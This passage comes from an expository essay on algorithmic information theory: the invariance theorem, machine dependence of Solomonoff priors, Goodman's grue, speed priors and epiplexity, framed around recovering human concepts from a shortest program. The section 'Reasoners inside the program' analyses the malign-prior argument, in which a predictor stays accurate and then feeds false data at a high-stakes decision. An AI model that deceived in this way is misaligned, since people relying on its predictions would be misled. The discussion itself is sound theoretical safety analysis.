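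### Why the difference is at most a constant

Call the two languages U and V, and suppose that both are universal, so that a program in either can imitate any program in the other. Let p be the shortest V program that prints a string s. Someone who has only a U computer can still use p by writing an interpreter for V in U and putting it in front of p. The combined program runs the interpreter, which reads p and prints s. Therefore

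K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter. The interpreter doesn't depend on s, so the same c works for every string. Swapping the languages gives K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + c′, where c′ is the length of an interpreter for U written in V. Together these make up the *invariance theorem*, and Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves it in much the same way.

The trick in the proof also has a practical use. The programmer Justine (2022) suggests compressing a file in an unusual language and attaching a 383-byte interpreter, so that people could open the file without installing anything. The interpreter adds the same 3,064 bits to every file.

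Interpreters can be very short. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a language invented in 2004 to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. Its programs only define functions and apply them to one another. The code 00 starts a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a row of 1s ending in a 0 stands for a variable. An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes. A program that copies its input takes 4 bits, so a string's complexity is at most its length plus 4 bits.

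*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives constants in both directions for a second tiny language, combinatory logic, which builds every program from two functions. The table adds two interpreters for languages less similar to lambda calculus.

| Interpreter for | Written in | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 130 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | 617 |
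| Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | Binary lambda calculus | 829 |
| A large dialect of Lisp | Binary lambda calculus | About 164,000 |

All of these are upper bounds, since somebody may find a shorter interpreter. The Lisp interpreter, *LambdaLisp*, is a single function that fills 42 pages. It supports text, 32-bit integers, classes and many other conveniences, so an interpreter for a plainer Lisp would be far shorter. The theorem also requires an interpreter in the opposite direction, and Tromp leaves writing a lambda calculus interpreter in Brainfuck as an exercise.

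An extra 829 bits hardly matters in a description of a billion bits, but it can change a program's weight under the Solomonoff prior by a factor of about 10²⁵⁰. *Law without law* (2017) fixes one universal machine arbitrarily, on the grounds that the priors for any two such machines always stay within a constant factor of each other. This is reasonable when the programs make different predictions. If one program's predictions save one bit a day compared with another's, the data will outweigh the other's 829-bit head start in less than two and a half years. The data can never outweigh that head start if the two programs make the same predictions.

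### Programs that predict alike

Suppose that programs A and B print exactly the same observations, past and future, and that no shorter program in either language does so.

| | Length of A | Length of B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| Second language | 112 bits | 104 bits | 256 to 1 for B |

Each new observation fits both programs equally well, so the odds never change. A learner that uses the first language will always favour A, and one that uses the second will always favour B. The complexity of the observations is 100 bits in one language and 104 in the other, and this 4-bit difference is well within the bound set by the invariance theorem. But the theorem only limits how much the lengths of the shortest programs differ, and two programs of nearly equal length can work in completely different ways.

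A and B might describe a dot that moves around a circle at a steady speed. Program A stores the dot's horizontal and vertical positions and calculates each new pair from the last by multiplying and adding. Program B stores an angle, increases it by a fixed amount at each step, and uses sines and cosines to calculate the dot's position. Only B represents the angle explicitly. The two programs would have to round their numbers in the same way to produce identical output. In a language with sines and cosines built in, B is probably shorter. In a language that has only arithmetic, A is probably shorter, because B would have to define sines and cosines first.

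None of this affects the predictions of Solomonoff's learner, which adds the two weights together. But it matters to someone who inspects the learner's highest-weighted program to look for a particular variable.

A change of language does less harm to recoverable concepts. For example, a short function can compute the angle from the two positions. If that function is short in one language, adding an interpreter gives a fairly short version in any similar language. The concept could still become hard to recover if the change of language also makes the learner switch from A to B, and no short function computes the concept from B's variables. The theorems about natural latents rule this out for some variables, but only when the two models meet the theorems' conditions.

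The invariance theorem also gives a rough test of which explicit concepts would survive a change of language. Suppose that in language V, the shortest program that uses a concept is g bits shorter than the shortest program that doesn't. In language U, the program with the concept needs at most c extra bits, because an interpreter can run it. The best program without the concept can be at most c′ bits shorter in U than in V, because a V interpreter could run the U version. The program with the concept is therefore still the shorter one if

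g > c + c′

This assumes that neither interpreter contains the concept or hides it. For lambda calculus and combinatory logic, c + c′ is 130 + 617 = 747 bits. The table of gliders saved about 950 bits on the Game of Life grid that started with 200 gliders, so switching between these two languages wouldn't remove it. In the collection of photographs that each show two animals of one species, naming the species once saves 5 bits per photograph, so about 200 photographs would be enough for this concept to survive the switch too.

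Savings of this kind grow with the data, while the interpreters stay the same length. For rich data, the choice of language should therefore have little effect on whether the shortest program uses a concept of species at all. It matters most when two sets of variables describe the data about equally well, like the angle and the two positions.

### Languages with an answer built in

A universal language doesn't have to be an ordinary one with a short interpreter, like those discussed so far. Müller takes a natural language and a string s of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program in that language. In a second language, the one-bit program 0 prints s. If a program starts with a 1, the computer ignores that bit and runs the rest as a program in the natural language.

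The second language is universal, and every program from the natural language is only one bit longer in it. Yet the algorithmic probability of s, the chance that a random program prints it, rises from about one in 2¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ to more than a half. The same construction would work if s were the complete record from the cameras in the diamond's vault. The shortest program for the record would then be a single bit and would contain no variables to find.

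This language looks like a cheat, and Müller tried to express mathematically what is wrong with it. Imitating the natural language in the bad one takes one bit, but imitating the bad language in the natural one requires all million bits of s. Perhaps unnatural languages are in general the ones that are hard to imitate in other languages.

Müller turned this into a random walk among computers. It starts with any universal computer reading random bits. After each bit, the computer behaves on the rest of its input like some computer, perhaps a different one, and the walk moves to that computer. If only one of the two possible bits leads to another universal computer, the walk takes that one. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each computer, that share would measure how natural the computer was, without anyone having to choose a language.

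The walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructs an endless series of universal computers in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, the third three, and so on. Unless all the bits it reads are 0s, each computer turns into the next one in the series. The chance of never leaving the series is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

so the walk has at least a 29% chance of wandering off forever. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each computer in it mostly imitates slightly changed copies of itself.

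The walk's probabilities do converge for some restricted collections of computers. In one of Müller's examples, a chosen string of bits returns any computer in the collection to a fixed starting machine. But the resulting probabilities depend on which string and machine someone chooses.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If the method works for a collection of computers, it works just as well after relabelling everything they print by a computable scheme that pairs each string with exactly one other. For example, one physicist might describe the particles in a box of gas by listing all the positions and then all the velocities, while another lists the velocities first. Neither order is the correct one, and Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail.

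That conclusion seems right for any method that treats all labellings alike, but it doesn't show that the remaining freedom always matters. A short routine can convert one physicist's list into the other's, so choosing one order over the other changes the complexity of the gas by perhaps a few hundred bits. Only a relabelling that takes a long program to describe can change complexities by a lot.

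### Requiring short interpreters

We could exclude Müller's bad language by picking an ordinary language as a reference and accepting only languages with short interpreters to and from it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers this requirement and objects that it just moves the arbitrary choice to the reference language. The paper's results also suggest that, for agents that act, the requirement would exclude too few languages.

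Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. AIXI weights every computable environment, as Solomonoff's learner weights programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. They pick any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and add an environment that is normal until the agent breaks the rule, after which all rewards are 0.

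Suppose the language gives this environment 1,024 times the weight of all the ordinary ones together. An agent that follows the rule sees what it would see in an ordinary world, so its observations never change those odds. It expects at most 1/1,025 of the maximum reward if it breaks the rule, because it is almost certain that it would lose all future reward. It therefore follows the rule as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, the agent could be stuck with a rule that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. An agent that cared only about its next reward would break the rule, because the penalty affects only later rewards.

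Leike and Hutter calculate how long the interpreters for such a language would be. Interpreting the reference language in the bad one takes only 10 bits in this example. An interpreter for the bad language, written in the reference language, needs little more than descriptions of the reference language, the rule and the odds, all of which can be short. Someone who accepted every language within a few thousand bits of a reference language could easily accept this one.

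The choice of language does much less harm in passive prediction. When Solomonoff's learner predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence, so changing the language can add only a limited number of mistakes. This bound is weak over short periods. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound doesn't rule out getting most of the first 1,000 bits wrong.

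More exploration helps AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were real. Such an agent would sometimes break the rule and discover that nothing terrible happened. An experiment can also help if two models of the vault agree about the footage but disagree about what a jeweller would find inside, because the owner can send for a jeweller. But no experiment could distinguish programs A and B, because they agree about every observation.

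### Whether simplicity can justify the choice

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that Solomonoff's method cannot justify a preference for simple theories. The choice of universal machine sets the prior weights of all hypotheses that are computable in a suitably loose sense. The method's real assumption is that one of these hypotheses is true, and calling the heavily weighted ones "simple" gives no further reason to believe them.

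Ideal learners that start with different machines will come to agree in their predictions as the data accumulate, so a common reply is that the choice of machine hardly matters. But nobody can build such a learner, because no program can compute Solomonoff's prior. Defenders therefore also appeal to approximations that computers can run, and the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that these don't always come to agree. Even for ideal learners, agreement about predictions wouldn't tell anyone whether to expect A or B.

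A result about memory makes physics look less promising as a way to settle which language is natural. Aghamohammadi, Mahoney and Crutchfield measure the simplicity of a process by how much information about the past a simulator has to store to generate the future with the right probabilities. They show in *The Ambiguity of Simplicity in Quantum and Classical Simulation* (2017) that one process can be simpler than another for a classical simulator but more complicated than the other for a quantum one.

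Two small processes show how this can happen. In one, a coin in a box has a 40% chance of turning over at each step. In the other, a working machine has a 2% chance of breaking down the next day, and a broken machine has an 8% chance of working again the next day. The table gives the average memory that a classical simulator and a standard quantum simulator need for each process.

| Process | Classical memory | Quantum memory |
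|---|---|---|
| Coin that turns over 40% of the time | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Machine that breaks down and gets repaired | 0.72 bits | 0.63 bits |

A classical simulator has to store whether the coin shows heads or tails, which takes one bit because the two are equally common. Storing whether the machine is working takes less than a bit on average, because it works 80% of the time. A quantum simulator can save memory by storing two situations in states that partly overlap, and the states can overlap more when the situations have more similar futures. Heads and tails have very similar futures, since the next toss is nearly even after either one, while a working machine and a broken one have less similar futures. The coin is therefore more complex than the machine for the classical simulator but much simpler for the quantum simulator.

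Memory and program length are different measures. A classical computer can also simulate a quantum one, though perhaps very slowly, so the invariance theorem still limits how far program lengths can differ. But the result means that "use whatever is physically simplest" isn't yet a definite instruction.

### Grue and natural predicates

Philosophers knew a form of this problem before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before 2050.

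Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on which words a language starts with. In English, "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a date. For someone who grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which swaps the two colours, "green" means "grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise", so "green" is the word that needs a date. If the date and the condition take 30 bits to write, an English speaker using Solomonoff's prior starts with odds of about a billion to one in favour of green emeralds, and a grue speaker starts with the same odds against them. Müller's relabelling of outputs generalises this swap.

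Unlike A and B, the two hypotheses about emeralds eventually disagree, and the first green emerald of 2050 would show that the grue speaker's prediction was wrong. A language could have odd words built in for a thousand different dates, but its interpreter, written in ordinary terms, would be long. The length of that interpreter measures how strange the vocabulary is, and it limits how many mistakes the vocabulary can cause.

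Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions, such as "green", over words with no such record, such as "grue". This gives a reason to favour human vocabulary, but the reason depends on human history, which is unavailable to a program that starts with only its observations.

David Lewis, who held that the laws of nature belong to the system of truths that best combines simplicity with strength, raised a more extreme case in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). For any theory, however complicated, one can define a predicate F that is true of exactly the things in worlds where the theory holds. The theory then shortens to "everything is F". Müller's one-bit program does the same for a string. Lewis concluded that comparisons of simplicity make sense only if the basic vocabulary stands for natural properties (mass and charge are the usual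 examples), which he thought physics was on its way to discovering.

"Diamond" isn't part of basic physics, but Lewis thought naturalness comes in degrees. *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) suggests that less natural classes owe what naturalness they have to chains of definitions connecting them to the most natural ones. On this view "diamond" would be fairly natural, because a chemist can define it as carbon atoms bonded in a certain repeating pattern. "Weed" would be much less natural, because its definition would have to mention gardeners and what they want. If Lewis is right, a program written in the language of physics should need only short definitions for some human concepts but very long ones for others.

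It isn't obvious how anyone would know which properties are natural. A theory could pass every test scientists can devise and still not be the best one because its vocabulary was wrong. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender avoid this problem in *A Better Best System Account of Lawhood* (2009) by measuring simplicity relative to a chosen vocabulary. Ecologists can look for the best system in terms of species and populations, and physicists in terms of particles, without either group having to claim that its terms refer to natural properties.

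Under this approach, the shortest program depends on the vocabulary people choose. Once they have chosen it, which program is shortest is a matter of fact, and the data determine which further concepts are worth defining. But if "diamond" is in the vocabulary from the start, its appearance in the program is weaker evidence that compression alone would have produced the concept.

### Measuring length in Python

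Ruthenis plans to have the compressor write in Python for the sake of the reader. The shortest description of the world may well use a language nobody has seen before. Under the rules in *Research Agenda*, the compressor must then define that language in Python, and the definition's length counts towards the total. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to proceed in locally simple steps.

Ruthenis supports this with a thought experiment in which people could work out the new language themselves, given some decades of research. A chain of ideas would lead from what they knew at the start to the finished language, and each step would have to be simple enough for somebody to discover. Ruthenis thinks the compressor would use the simplest such chain.

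Python solves part of the problem because its definition contains no hidden million-bit string and no command that means "everything is F". Anything strange has to appear in the output itself, so a reader can at least start from familiar terms and work towards understanding it.

But the shortest definition of a concept can skip the steps by which people could discover it. Suppose people could reach a new concept through ten intermediate ideas of 50 bits each, or 500 bits in total, while a direct definition takes 400. The compressor would use the direct definition unless the intermediate ideas saved at least 100 bits elsewhere. People may need the ten ideas to understand the concept, but a search for the shortest program only minimizes total length. One could cap the size of each step, but a learner could get round the cap by writing an interpreter for a new language in Python and giving it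 a very long input, as it could in the scheme for oak trees.

Even if a language's definition is short and easy to learn, its programs may be hard to understand. A patient reader could learn the three codes of binary lambda calculus in an afternoon. Tromp gives a 167-bit program in it that lists the prime numbers, but the program consists of nested functions and numbered variables, and no part of it looks like division or a factor. Tromp compares it with a line of Haskell, a language designed for human programmers, that does the same job in 23 characters, or 184 bits. A Haskell programmer can read that line as "go through the numbers from 2 upwards and drop any that shares a factor with one already kept". The lambda calculus program is shorter but far harder to understand. The Haskell line is this short only because Haskell already has a name for the greatest common factor.

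The invariance theorem also limits Python's influence on long descriptions. The compressor can define a new language once and then use it for everything else. Suppose that the definition takes 10,000 bits and makes the rest of the description 0.1% shorter. Defining the language then saves bits overall if the rest would otherwise be longer than 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte. The program's length would still be measured in Python, but nearly all of its text would be in the new language.

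Ruthenis thinks that at least the definition of the new language couldn't be an opaque neural network, because each of the network's parameters would add to the total length. That is true if the program has to list the parameters, but it could instead contain the much shorter code that trains the network. Fabrice Bellard's text compressor NNCP works this way. Its decompressor starts with an untrained network, uses the network's predictions to decode the first stretch of data, trains the network on that stretch, and moves on to the next. The compressor goes through the same steps, so neither needs a stored copy of the parameters. Ruthenis could fairly reply that a well-organised description would be even shorter, and nobody has shown otherwise. But then the argument depends on the claim that the world has a neat structure, and counting length in Python adds little to it.

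The theorem concerns length and doesn't limit running time. This leaves a similar gap when Ruthenis infers from an interpreter's fixed length that translating the model into a readable language would add only a fixed amount of computation. An interpreter usually slows every step of a program, and finding a short program in a given language can take far longer than running it. According to *LambdaLisp*, some lambda calculus interpreters seem to repeat the same calculations unless the programmer arranges the code to prevent it.

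Ruthenis expects some code golf and hopes to reduce it with practical adjustments and *regularisation*, which means adding penalties for unwanted features. This is sensible, but penalising unreadable code adds a requirement beyond shortness. That moves the proposal closer to Demski's view that something other than length has to divide a program into meaningful parts.

People could choose a language with more human concepts built in. Python's standard library already includes the names of the days and months, so a program can refer to Tuesday in a few characters. Someone could add a much larger library that defines diamonds, doors and thieves, or use a prior learned from code that people have written. Where two sets of variables predict equally well, this could permanently settle the choice in favour of the human ones. A library the size of the LambdaLisp interpreter would take up only about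 20 kilobytes.

A library built into the programming language can shorten a program by no more than about the library's own length, because the program could otherwise have included the library itself. A 164,000-bit library could therefore offset the advantage of a rival set of variables that predicted the footage slightly better, saving one bit an hour, for at most about nineteen years of footage. If the rival set saved ten bits a second, its program would be shorter after less than five hours of footage.

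## What the shortest program contains when running time is free and when it is limited

Kolmogorov complexity counts a program's length and ignores its running time. On this measure, a program that takes a trillion years to print its first bit is simpler than a fast program that is one bit longer. A learner that searched for the shortest program could therefore predict the footage from the diamond's vault by simulating the universe from its beginning and copying the signal from one camera. Such a program might have no variable for a tree, a person or a diamond. But no real computer could run it, so a learner with limited time has to predict in some other way.

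### Physics and a rule for finding the observer

Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), asks how a program might predict what a particular person will type next. It could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe. Simulating the universe takes far more computation than simulating a room, but the universe may take fewer bits to describe, because it probably began in a much simpler state than a room with a person in it. But the program then also has to locate the typist within the simulated universe.

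Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), quotes a formula from the computer engineer Wei Dai for the length of such a program. In words, it is

K(laws) + K(start state | laws) + K(location | laws and start state)

The last term is the length of the locating rule, which picks out the observer's data from everything else in the simulated universe. Coordinates alone take less than 50 bytes. The observable universe contains about 4 × 10⁸⁹ cubic millimetres, so choosing one of them takes about 300 bits, and choosing a millisecond since the Big Bang takes about 70 more.

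But the camera moves through space with the Earth, so the rule has to follow it and convert the state of its circuits into the right 0s and 1s. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano gives the example of a universe whose physics is the Game of Life. A stored dataset would be the magnetisation of part of a hard drive, which would look like a random arrangement of cells travelling at high speed, and a program would need a lot of extra code to read it. The locating rule also gets longer when there is more to choose from. In a universe large enough to contain every possible 10,000-bit recording, picking out the right one would take about 10,000 bits, as many as writing it down.

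Solomonoff's learner always has to count this rule toward a program's length. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* calls the method "Cartesian" because it assumes a strict boundary between the reasoner and the world. The learner is given the data, and any hypothesis about physics needs a further hypothesis that connects the physical world to the data.

If this program contains any explicit human concepts, they are probably in the locating rule. A rule like "find the first camera on a planet with life" could replace the coordinates, which take a few hundred bits, but only if "camera" and "life" could be defined in terms of physics in fewer bits. That seems unlikely. A definition of "pixel" is more likely to appear because it could shorten the code that decodes the signal, while a definition of "tree" would help neither to locate the data nor to decode it.

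### A short model with a vast number of variables

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues work through a small version of this in which people live in a Game of Life universe. The people can see only how many cells are on in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. The predictor starts with a probability for every history of the grid that obeys the game's rule. It discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far and uses the rest to predict the next counts.

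A few hundred bits might be enough to state this procedure if the starting probabilities are simple, such as a coin toss for every cell. But running it would be infeasible, because a block of a million cells has 2¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible start states, and each count provides at most 20 bits of information about which one is right.

The people use a short list of objects. An "A" has four cells and stays still, a "D" has five and moves diagonally, and an "E" has 13 and moves along the rows or columns. They call anything they can't identify "active" or "stable". They also have rough rules. For example, an active region decays into an A on 5% of steps and emits a D on 2%. Written out in full, these objects and rules could easily be longer than the predictor's procedure, and they predict less well, but a person can use them.

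With unlimited running time, adding the list to the predictor would make it longer without improving any prediction, because the histories already include everything that gliders do. The translator can still recover the objects. To find the probability of a D in some place, it adds up the probabilities of all the remaining histories that have the right five cells there.

### Whether simple laws make other descriptions redundant

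The commenter who objected to Ruthenis's account of the universe's history made the same point about physics, arguing that if simple laws and a starting state already generate everything, mentioning chemistry or markets only makes the description longer. Three replies came up in the discussion that followed.

One idea was that high-level structure might shorten the description of the start state. Even if the start looked like featureless chaos, a program could describe a later, more orderly state and run the known laws of physics backwards from it. Ruthenis soon saw that this wasn't enough, because a program needs only one moment that is simple to describe, and every other moment could be a mess without making the program longer. Ruthenis offered $20 to the commenter who raised the objection.

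The commenter suggested another reply, that noise might keep entering the universe. The start state would then no longer determine the history, so the program would have to record the noise as well. This would make the program longer, but it wouldn't make "chemistry" worth defining. If the laws give the right probability for each event, no code is shorter on average than the one based on those probabilities. A higher-level description could help only if the noise had a pattern that the laws didn't predict. The commenter made a similar point about two-part codes, that if the start state is noise and the laws are simple, the model part contains only the laws.

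Ruthenis's main argument was about precision. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes the state of a system, and each step doubles the number and drops the whole part. Each step makes the state depend on one more binary digit of the starting number, so predicting 1,000 steps ahead requires about 1,000 more digits. If real physics works like this, the further ahead the program has to predict, the longer its description of the start state must be. Ruthenis argued that the program could specify those digits compactly using high-level facts about the future, because many small details in the past had to be right for, say, a particular organism to exist.

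This seems to work only if the start state is unusual. Suppose the laws and a typical start state gave some organism a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of existing. Learning that it exists then provides 50 bits of information about the start state, but stating that it exists also takes 50 bits in an efficient code, so nothing is saved. A saving requires a shorter description of the organism, and in that case the start state had a hidden pattern that made the organism more likely. The commenter also noted that if the endless digits followed a simple rule, a Solomonoff learner could work out the rule and recover the exact microscopic state, and that program would probably be shorter than one that used abstractions. The precision argument therefore works only if no short program can generate the digits.

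So when running time is unlimited, only the reply about the start state holds, and only for concepts that help to describe that state. "Gliders" helped to describe the grid that began with 200 of them. The early universe was nearly uniform, with slight variations in density, so concepts from cosmology are more likely to shorten its description than everyday concepts are. Noise and imprecision matter much more to a learner that doesn't have time to add up the probabilities of every microscopic history.

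### Reasoners inside the program

The shortest program might not simulate our universe directly. In 2016 Christiano argued that much of the weight in the Solomonoff prior may be on programs that contain intelligent beings who are deliberately predicting our data.

The argument starts with a short program that simulates a universe with simple laws for long enough that life evolves. The program's output comes from some part of that universe, for example one cell sampled at regular intervals. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple and realise that any learner elsewhere who uses Solomonoff's method gives their universe some weight. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to control the places a short program would be likely to sample. They use those places to send the data the learner would see, which keeps their program consistent with the learner's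 observations. Then, when the learner faces an important decision, they send false data.

Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly for a while and then deceives need not be longer than one that stays honest, because nobody has to write the deception into it. The deception follows from what the inhabitants decide to do, just as gliders follow from the rule of Conway's Game of Life.

A detour through another universe could save bits by shortening the locating rule. A program that simulates our universe has to pick out one camera's data from everything that exists, including the insides of stars. The inhabitants of the other universe would consider only data that someone uses to make important decisions, which is a much smaller set. The table illustrates the comparison with invented numbers, except for the 128 bits, which is Xu's rough estimate for a Game of Life universe that produces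 intelligent life.

| Part of the description | Our physics and a locating rule | Reasoners in another universe |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoners' universe | 0 bits | 128 bits |
| Their output channel, and the chance that they try | 0 bits | 50 bits |
| Our laws and start state | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Picking out the camera's data | 600 bits | 300 bits |
| Total | 1,600 bits | 1,478 bits |

Which program is shortest depends on how many bits the reasoners save in the last step. Xu guesses that they could concentrate on one in a million to one in a billion of the universes, those where people measure length in a suitable language, and on one in a thousand of the decisions made there. That would save 30 to 40 bits. With a saving of 40 bits instead of 300, the program for our own physics would be shorter by 138 bits. But Xu also guesses that a learner's observations would include at least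 a megabyte of information showing that someone is using this prior for an important decision. Any program that fits the observations would have to account for all of that information, and a megabyte is more than enough to describe a suitable universe of reasoners.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* mainly objects that the reasoners couldn't know which part of their universe the program was printing, because its output affects nothing inside the simulation and they could never observe it. If the program had 80 output instructions and each could be any of three types, the reasoners would face 3⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities, and intelligence would not help them choose. Christiano replied that they could control many possible channels at once, for instance by building huge structures or producing the highest-energy events in their universe. They would only have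 to do better than a camera whose builders knew nothing about the program, and a rule that reads such a camera is very complicated. Christiano thought the camera's main advantage was that it exists earlier in history, when there is less to confuse it with.

The same critic pointed out that a program could include an instruction to restrict itself to important decisions. It would then need no reasoners, so nothing in it would have a motive to deceive anyone. Christiano and the critic disagreed about whether that instruction would take fewer bits than describing a universe in which somebody thinks of the idea, and the answer is unclear.

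Wyeth used to reject the argument and now takes it more seriously. A Solomonoff learner assigns low probability to running on a computer inside the world it is predicting, so evidence that it is could make strange explanations look better than they should. But Wyeth says that for the argument to work, the other universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have enough computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they can never visit. The hypothesis also becomes less probable each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't dangerous in practice.

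If a program like this were the shortest, its explicit variables would be the cells or particles of a universe we have never observed. To recover the concept "diamond", the diamond's owner would have to find the part of that universe where its inhabitants keep their model of ours. Because their computers would be limited, their model might well use high-level variables, but these would be the ones that suited the inhabitants.

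### Charging for running time

One way to rule out very slow programs is to count running time as part of a program's complexity. Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time)

over all programs p that print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, applies a similar penalty to prediction. In a simple version of it, a program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length, divided by its running time.

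The logarithm keeps this penalty small. Suppose a learner must predict where a lone glider will be after four million steps. The table compares two ways to do this, again with invented but plausible numbers.

| Method | Length | Operations | Levin total | Allowed under a limit of a million operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the cells at every step | 400 bits | 1 billion | 430 bits | No |
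| Recognise the glider and move it a million cells along the diagonal | 700 bits | 1,000 | 710 bits | Yes |

The glider method is a million times faster, but under Levin's measure that speedup saves only 20 bits, far fewer than it takes to define a glider, so the best program still works cell by cell. If the number of operations is strictly limited, the cell-by-cell program exceeds the limit, and the best program that remains contains an explicit definition of a glider.

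The same is true of the universe. If simulating its history took 10¹²⁰ operations, the penalty would be about 400 bits, and a rival program could need that many bits just to define a few concepts. Quantum physics may change this. With the known methods for simulating it exactly on an ordinary computer, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of particles, so the penalty, which is the logarithm of the number of steps, grows in proportion to the number of particles. The penalty would then be far too large for any program that simulated a planet atom by atom.

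One commenter on Wyeth's essay prefers a learner that considers only programs up to a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. This learner keeps a version of Solomonoff's guarantee, because its total error exceeds that of any good predictor within the limits by at most about that predictor's length in bits. Another commenter objected that these limits would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it is so inefficient, and that the remaining programs wouldn't be scientific theories in the usual sense. The first commenter answered that most science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations and abstractions that allow prediction with little computation.

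That answer is encouraging for anyone hoping to find concepts in the program. But the objector also pointed out that people judge a theory by its own complexity, without adding the complexity of the approximations they use to apply it. A learner with a strict time limit has only the approximations, so it has to count them. The objector also suspected that the search might find a program that is itself a general-purpose learner, in which case we would have to ask again which concepts that learner uses.

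### Structure and apparent randomness

Another limitation of Levin complexity is that it can be low for data a learner can't predict. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a long string that looks random. The long string has low Levin complexity because a short, fast program prints it. But someone who doesn't know the seed can't predict the string, so a measure of what a learner can find in the data should treat it as noise.

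Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that does this. They take the two-part code of minimum description length and allow only models that run within a time limit T. A model here is a program P that can both generate samples and calculate the probability of any given data. The best model, P*, is the one that minimises

length of P + the average of log₂(1/P(X))

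where X is the data. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the average number of bits that P* leaves to be recorded is the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity thus measures the structure that a learner with this much time would put into its model, and time-bounded entropy measures what would look random to it.

Suppose a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. In ordinary information theory, the output contains 128 bits of information. For an observer with limited computing time, it has almost a million bits of entropy and close to zero epiplexity, because the computation makes the output look random without adding anything the observer could learn.

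Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata, which are like the Game of Life but have a single row of cells. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so 8 bits can specify any of the 256 possible rules. The researchers trained networks of the kind used for language models to predict a row of 64 cells from the random row 48 steps earlier.

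| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats and is easy to reverse | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | High | Low |
| 54 | Mixes order and disorder | Medium | High |

The networks mastered rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly and absorbing more information. All three rules are equally short, and with unlimited time the best model for each would apply the rule 48 times. The differences in epiplexity appear only because the networks couldn't do that.

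A second experiment with rule 54 compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. The direct network did better when computing power was low, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. At a certain point the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think that the direct network had been learning to recognise gliders and the results of their collisions, while the step-by-step network had learned the short rule. The measurements fit this explanation well, but they cover only how much the networks learned, and can't by themselves show that what the direct network learned was about gliders.

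The amounts are also estimates. Nobody can search every program that runs within a time limit, so the researchers searched among neural networks, and a very different kind of program might be shorter. Their rougher method adds up how far a network's prediction error during training exceeds its final error. Their more rigorous method counts the bits needed to reproduce a training run in which one network learns from data generated by another. The rougher method usually gives results several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

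A predictor can need variables that the program behind the data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote a murder-mystery example from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. To predict the name the detective is about to announce, a reader has to work out from the clues who did it. The novelist may have picked the murderer before inventing the clues.

To test this, the researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the network. The network learned to do as well as possible, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were trying every combination. Hiding a few cells raised the epiplexity. In an easier version, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the network saw only part of the table. The network learned to use the part it could see and to estimate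 the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the network could see all or none of it, because only the partly hidden table required both skills.

### Which variables a time limit favours

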